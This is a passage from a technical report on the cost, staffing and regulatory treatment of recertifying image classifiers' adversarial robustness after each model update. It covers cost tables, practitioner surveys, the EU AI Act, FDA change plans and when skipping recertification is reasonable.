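Balachandran divides one error probability among a series of audits, which guarantees that a false verdict is unlikely anywhere in the series. But if each of twelve updates truly loses half a point, all twelve would correctly pass, because each loss is within the one-point tolerance. Dividing the tolerance ε by twelve would stop the decline, but it would take up to 144 times as many labels, since the number of labels grows with 1/ε².

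Comparing each version with the best one approved so far is much easier. The model then never falls more than one tolerance below its best, apart from sampling error. For certified accuracy on a fixed test set, this takes no extra computing if the operator has kept the results for each image. The operator does need to replace the test images occasionally, or developers will start to tune their models to them.

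### One year of updates

Consider a small image classifier with randomized smoothing. In one year it goes through twelve quantized or lightly tuned builds, four full retrainings and one change of architecture. The budget rests on these figures and assumptions:

- The operator certifies 10,000 test images for each version, at one required radius.
- The current network is a DLA and the new one a RegNetX. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained these on CIFAR-10 in 35.60 and 15.39 hours with SmoothMix, and in 3.46 and 3.44 hours by imitating an existing robust model.
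- Certification takes 9.8 seconds per image with 100,000 noisy copies or 1.2 seconds with early stopping, as Lin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. That is 27.2 or 3.3 hours per version.
- Quantization and light tuning take no significant computing time.
- A graphics processor costs $3 an hour and staff cost $100 an hour. Both prices are assumptions, and the processor price applies to every card in the published timings.
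- Each update takes two hours of staff time, and each time-saving method takes eight hours to set up. These are also assumptions.

| | Full repetition | Early stopping | Early stopping and imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, hours | 158 | 158 | 17 |
| Certification, hours | 463 | 57 | 57 |
| Processor cost | $1,862 | $643 | $222 |
| Staff cost | $3,400 | $4,200 | $5,000 |
| Total | $5,262 | $4,843 | $5,222 |
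| Wait for each retrained model, one processor | 63 hours | 39 hours | 7 hours |

Early stopping alone has the lowest total cost. Adding imitation cuts the computing by another two thirds but saves only $422, which does not cover a day of set-up. Staff time is 65% of the cost of full repetition and 96% of the cost in the last column. For a classifier of this size, the staff time needed to set up an elaborate scheme can easily cost more than the computing it saves.

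Reusing old votes would not improve the mix. Reuse made certification at most 4.1 times as fast in tests by Ugare and colleagues, while early stopping makes it eight times as fast. Imitation is also a poor choice when a model is retrained because the labelling rules have changed.

With branch and bound, Melis and colleagues' timings are 7.4 hours for training and 73 for certification. At that rate, repeating both in full takes 1,278 hours over the year, or about $3,800 of processor time. Starting from old trees would save about 21 hours on each of the twelve builds if all of them qualified. The total saving of $756 is slightly less than the cost of the set-up. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 400 to 100 seconds would save about 28 hours on every version and requires no new software, though some images would lose their certificates. Searching for new settings after the change of architecture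 could cost more than the rest of the year's computing, since Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,552 hours for their search and its verification.

### Waiting for the certificate

The table leaves out the delay from verification, which can matter more than the processor bill. The verification run that took De Palma about 12 days on one processor would take up 40% of a 30-day release cycle. During that time, the operator can either keep the old model in service or run the new one without certificates.

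If the operator waits, every model is already 12 days old when it enters service. This adds 12g to the average daily cost in the earlier formula. With g at $10 and each update costing $2,000, the best schedule costs $200 a day without the delay and $320 with it. The best interval is still 20 days, because the delay adds the same amount whatever the interval.

Much of the wait can be spent on images that never get a certificate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about networks with certified training. At the worst timeout rate, 14.33%, a test set of 10,000 images would take almost 17 days of processor time on queries that time out without a certificate.

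The simplest remedy is to rent more processors for a shorter time. Twelve processors would finish De Palma's run in about a day, and the 288 processor-hours would still cost $864 at the assumed price. An operator who cannot get that many can certify the most important inputs first, release the model when those are done, and mark the remaining certificates as pending.

### Inputs that reverse the choice

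| Input | Assumed value | What changes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Processor price | $3 an hour | Below about $2, full repetition costs least; above about $5.70, imitation pays as well |
| Set-up time for each method | 8 hours | Above about 12 hours, full repetition costs least; below about 4, imitation pays as well |
| Cost of delay | Not counted | Above about $65 a day, imitation pays |
| Period | One year | From the second year, both methods pay because the set-up is complete |
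| Required certificate | One radius | If each image needs its own radius, full repetition costs least |

The last row follows because early stopping only determines whether an image reaches a chosen radius. Reusing votes gives a radius for each image, but at σ = 0.25 Ugare and colleagues' average speedup for quantized networks was at most 1.42. That speedup would save less than $300 across the twelve builds.

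Using a larger model changes the result more than anything in the table. Sun and colleagues' denoiser and classifier would need 141 seconds per image, so certifying all 17 versions would cost about $20,000. If early stopping saved the same proportion as before, it would cut that to about $2,400, and its set-up cost would hardly matter.

The number of retrainings can also be adjusted. In the small example, a retraining costs about $390 with full repetition and $220 with both time-saving methods. By the square-root rule, the best interval between retrainings is about 25% shorter at the lower cost, so part of the saving is better spent on retraining more often.

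## Organisational and regulatory obstacles to repeated certification

Anyone who budgets for certification assumes that someone has the job of certifying each new model and the authority to hold back one that fails. Interviews and surveys suggest that few organisations have such a person, but these studies covered defences against attacks in general, not certificates.

There seems to be no published account of a production system whose operator recertifies its robustness at each release. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research projects as still at a low level of technology readiness. Some operators may recertify without publishing the fact. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) mentions that industry may already have useful defences against model copying, a different attack, that never appear in academic papers. But the practitioner studies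 give little reason to expect many unpublished cases of recertification.

### Missing knowledge and missing owners

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about adversarial machine learning, which covers altered inputs, tampered training data and the theft of models or data. Nearly half did not know of the subject, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers recruited participants through the freelancing platform Upwork, so the sample may not represent staff at large companies.

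Large organisations were not much better prepared in an earlier study. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 were not securing their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem.

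It was also unclear who should handle adversarial attacks. Only one of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked with a team responsible for them. Others thought the job belonged to the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company. The people who collected the data, built the models and ran the security systems often knew little about each other's work, so an engineer who changes a model's weights may not know that the model has a certificate.

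Engineers can also remove a defence without recognising it as one. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews with practitioners. Defences specific to machine learning came up in eight of them, but practitioners had often built these into the pipeline without thinking of them as security. Adding noise in a smoothed classifier could easily look like a slow and pointless preprocessing step. Deleting it to speed up the service invalidates every certificate, though accuracy on ordinary images may even improve.

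### Incentives and release goals

Practitioners mostly learn what their projects, clients and courses require, and Mink and colleagues found that these requirements hardly ever include adversarial attacks. Experience of an attack seems to matter more. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and counted each organisation's safeguards, such as documentation and incident response plans. Organisations had more safeguards if they had suffered an incident, expected one, or had used machine learning in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference.

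Only three respondents described an incident that involved altered inputs, and two of them doubted that the alteration was deliberate. Respondents who considered such attacks irrelevant usually said that outsiders could not reach the inputs, that the attack did not fit their application, or that nobody had a motive.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. About a quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, the inputs, the model or its outputs. But 34.6% gave outsiders enough access to attempt an attack with altered inputs, even without seeing the weights. The survey did not measure how many of those attempts would succeed.

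Even a team that wants a defence must balance it against other goals. Mink and colleagues heard that project schedules left no time for it. One participant, a defence contractor, estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy, because wrong predictions cost it money. This seriously hinders certified training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

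Ready-made tools would help, since many participants said they would look for a defence in the libraries or cloud services they already used. None knew of one, and one participant reported that reproducing the results of research papers was never straightforward. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, some security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks, so they saw no need to add defences.

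### Updates fall between existing checks

Software companies routinely patch security problems, but *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that patching is much harder with modern machine learning. Kumar and colleagues could not say how a company should confirm that a patched model works as well as the old one and no longer has the same weakness.

According to Balachandran, the usual checks on an update in 2026 are a fixed test set, labels for a random sample of live traffic, or an A/B test, which sends some users to the new model and compares business results. These checks would miss a loss of robustness because they do not include altered inputs. Only one of the participants Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards.

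Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from small samples. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that concern about attacks was associated with experience in security but not with experience in machine learning. The p-values were 0.035 and 0.056 respectively, which in a sample of 12 is no evidence of a real difference between the two kinds of experience.

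For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six people at banks and consultancies in early 2025. A team leader at a bank said that his team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against manipulation. An up-to-date certificate could be a reason for such a buyer to adopt a system. But another interviewee said that auditors would reject a system if nobody could explain how it had reached a conclusion. A certificate does not help with this, because it shows that an answer is stable but does not explain how the system reached it.

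### Who pays and who benefits

| Party | What repeated certification costs them | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Time, later releases and lower measured accuracy | Little, unless robustness is one of their targets |
| Operator | Computing, staff and delayed improvements | Fewer successful attacks and evidence for auditors |
| Supplier of a base model | A run for each version, and less freedom to change it | An advantage with customers who ask for certificates |
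| People the system affects | Sometimes less accurate answers | Protection from attacks they could not prevent themselves |

Grosse and colleagues' 2023 paper assumes that organisations adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage they expect it to prevent. Suppose that certifying every update costs $5,000 a year, roughly the budget of the small classifier in the earlier example, and has a 2% chance each year of preventing $1 million of damage from a faulty update. The expected saving is $20,000, four times the cost. But if nine tenths of the damage would fall on customers, the operator would expect to save only $2,000 and would have no financial reason to certify. A contract or liability rule that made the operator pay for more than a quarter of the damage would give it one.

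The same problem can arise inside a company. If managers judge the development team on accuracy and release dates, the team bears the costs of certification, while the security department gets the benefit in the form of avoided attacks. The company can correct this by making certified accuracy a release target and paying for certification from a central budget.

### When a supplier owns the model

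Customers often depend on suppliers to tell them when a model has changed. One person Karaosman and colleagues interviewed said that nobody tells users when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with 15 practitioners, reports that companies could not assure their own clients that their AI systems were secure, because their vendors had given them no assurance.

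Customers may also assume that the supplier has dealt with robustness. Ten of the organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues relied on machine learning as a hosted service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

Without the weights, the customer can certify the model only by smoothing, and has to pay for a query on every noisy copy of an input. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, certifying 500 inputs with 10,000 copies each costs $5,000 for every version of the model.

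A supplier could certify each version of a model once for all its customers. This would avoid much repeated work, but customers would learn only part of what they need to know, because their inputs may look nothing like the supplier's test set. The supplier could run the verifier on examples from each customer, but the customer would then have to share data that may be confidential.

A supplier's certificates also stop applying when the customer changes the weights. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tuned third-party models. They would need to certify the fine-tuned models themselves, though those who fine-tune on their own machines at least have the weights.

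A contract can solve part of this problem. The customer needs four commitments:

- The supplier keeps each version available for a stated period.
- It gives notice before changing the weights, number format or processing steps.
- It identifies the version behind every answer.
- It provides either the certification results for that version or enough free queries to repeat them.

A small customer may be unable to demand such terms. It could still build its own smoothed classifier on weights it stores itself, but this model would sometimes lag behind the supplier's latest one.

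### How the EU AI Act treats an update

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help manage road traffic. Before releasing such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks that a provider should address where appropriate, but it does not prescribe a method. A provider can therefore rely on attack tests, input checks or other controls instead of a mathematical certificate.

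The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system is substantially modified after release. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The end of a certificate is therefore not in itself a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider specified in advance, assessed and documented.

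Certified accuracy is useful because it gives a retraining plan a clear numerical limit. For example, a provider might document a plan to retrain a traffic camera's classifier every month and to release a new version only if its certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 is at least 60%. A version that reaches only 52% would fall outside the plan, and if the lower accuracy affects compliance with the robustness requirement, the provider would need a new assessment before releasing it.

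A provider that cites certified accuracy in its documentation has to keep the figure current. Competitors may not have this duty, and those that cite only attack tests can repeat them in far less time than recertification takes. Without a reward for the stronger evidence, providers have some reason not to mention certificates at all.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and set an August 2028 deadline for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval. In *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Parliament also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the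 reform is mostly cosmetic and has only bought time.

The transition rules could discourage large updates. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company could therefore have a legal reason to keep an old model that drift has made less accurate.

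The Act can also make a customer responsible for an update. A company takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a third party's system, puts its own brand on it or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A customer that fine-tunes a supplier's model may then have to show that the result is robust. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. The customer can use this requirement to ask for the contract terms listed above.

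Providers will also have to keep logs under Article 12 and monitor their systems after release under Article 72. Balachandran proposes the DISCERN audit as evidence for this, because each run records the tolerance, the confidence level, the verdict and the number of labels used. DISCERN compares accuracy, so an operator of a certified model should also record a hash of the weights, the noise level or verifier settings, and certified accuracy at each required radius.

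### Medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for some medical device updates in advance. An application for a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

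The FDA does not require certificates, but a manufacturer could include them in the testing protocol. A plan for an X-ray classifier might require certified accuracy to stay above 60% and no more than 2% of the test images to lose their certificates. The plan should compare each version with the best one so far to prevent bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates.

US law also requires manufacturers of internet-connected devices to fix critical security flaws as soon as possible. A fix that leaves the model's weights and arithmetic unchanged does not affect the certificates. If a fix changes the model, the manufacturer may have to release it before a long verification run finishes. The plan should therefore specify what happens until verification finishes, for example that a clinician reviews every result.

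In the EU, Japan and other countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, car manufacturers must have a management system for software updates, which an authority inspects. For each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether it affects any system that needed approval, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The regulation also requires records of software versions and protection against tampering. A robustness certificate needs the same kind of version record, so a carmaker could add its certification results to the system it already has.

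| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan | UN Regulation No. 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer can settle in advance | Changes described in the first assessment | Listed changes, with tests and pass marks | The process for assessing updates |
| What can require new approval | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A significant change outside the plan | A change that affects an approved system |
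| Does it require mathematical certificates? | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | In use | In force |

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard for using formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers stability, which means that a network's output stays the same throughout a given range of inputs. A deterministic certificate proves this property. The standard also covers how strongly the output varies with the input, how much individual inputs contribute to it, and which states a system can reach when a network controls it.

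The standard applies throughout a system's life, including after release. Operators can use it to describe what they proved, over which inputs and by which method, in terms an auditor can check. But it sets no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so operators still have to decide how robust the model should be and justify that choice. Following the standard is voluntary, and under the AI Act a standard creates a presumption of compliance only if the EU has cited it in the Official Journal.

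### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness is not yet ready to provide security in practice. They complain that researchers rarely compare the computing resources different methods need. Papers usually list the hardware and sometimes the total computing time, but a user also needs to know how much memory a method takes and how well the work divides across processors. The annual verification competition controls for hardware but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks, so its results cannot help an operator choose between the three families of methods.

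They also consider the software immature and suggest OpenDP as a model for improvement. OpenDP is an open-source project for privacy software that checks both its code and the proofs behind it. A similar shared project would also help with updates, because operators could test several methods on the same model without adapting a separate research prototype for each.

Cullen and colleagues' most serious objection is that the word "guarantee" may give users false confidence. A certificate covers only a limited set of changes to an input, and a wrong prediction can also be certified. A company that overlooks these limits might neglect its other defences. Certificates can also help an attacker, because each one reveals a region that contains no adversarial examples and so narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see them. An operator can follow this advice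 and still be open with customers by publishing certified accuracy for the whole test set and showing the results for individual inputs only to auditors.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still makes a model more secure, but they expect misplaced confidence to outweigh the benefit. They give no measurements of how certificates affect users' behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from the practitioner studies, in which some analysts trusted popular libraries to be secure and a bank's data scientist believed that ordinary security measures covered attacks on its models. These cases make overconfidence plausible, but they don't show that certificates cause it.

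How much a partial guarantee helps depends on whether the attacker can choose the input. Suppose 60% of a model's inputs are certified against every change the attacker can make. Someone who has to alter one particular road sign has a 60% chance of finding it protected, but a malware author can try many programs. If the author picks five independently, the chance that at least one has no certificate is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The model may still resist an attack using that program, but this is not guaranteed.

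The guarantee is more useful if the operator acts on missing certificates. Cullen and colleagues regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable, actionable information that these methods give. If the system answers only when it can certify the input, and sends the rest to a person, no attack within the required radius can change an automatic answer. In this example, people would handle 40% of the inputs. If an update cut the certified share from 60% to 50%, their workload would rise by a quarter. Certifying a test sample before release would show this in time to hire more staff or reject the update.

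### When it is reasonable not to repeat certification

Running a verifier checks a model's robustness but does not improve it, so it is useful only if the result can change what the operator does, for instance by leading them to stop a release or send more cases to human review. If the operator would release the update regardless of the result, the money is better spent elsewhere.

*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) extends risk management beyond the model to the design of the larger system and managers' decisions about acceptable risk. A bank could require a second check for large payments, and a carmaker could have its cars check the camera's speed-limit reading against a map. These measures limit the damage from a wrong answer whatever its cause, and they remain valid after a model update.

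Limiting queries can also help. In the comparison of published attacks that Grosse and colleagues used in 2023, nine of the eleven attacks that worked without model access needed at least 100 queries. A service that allows each customer fewer than 100 would block those nine, unless the attacker opened several accounts. The limit would not stop someone who developed the attack on a similar model and sent only the finished input.

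| Situation | Is it reasonable not to repeat certification? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot submit or alter inputs | Usually, as long as access stays closed |
| The likely attacks fall outside the certified changes, such as rotations | Yes, but the system needs another defence |
| A wrong answer does little harm, or another check catches it | Usually |
| The margin rule shows that the certificates survive the update | Yes, because the operator still has valid certificates |
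| Outsiders can submit unlimited inputs, and a wrong answer can cause serious harm | No, unless another control reduces the risk enough |
| Most of the harm would fall on people who did not agree to the risk | Not on the operator's costs alone |
| A contract, an approval or advertising relies on the certificates | No, unless the operator first withdraws or changes the claim |

An operator who decides not to repeat certification should record the reason and what would lead it to reconsider, such as public access to the service or a first attack. It also must not describe the new model as certified. The old results can stay on file under the old version number in case the operator needs to roll back the update.
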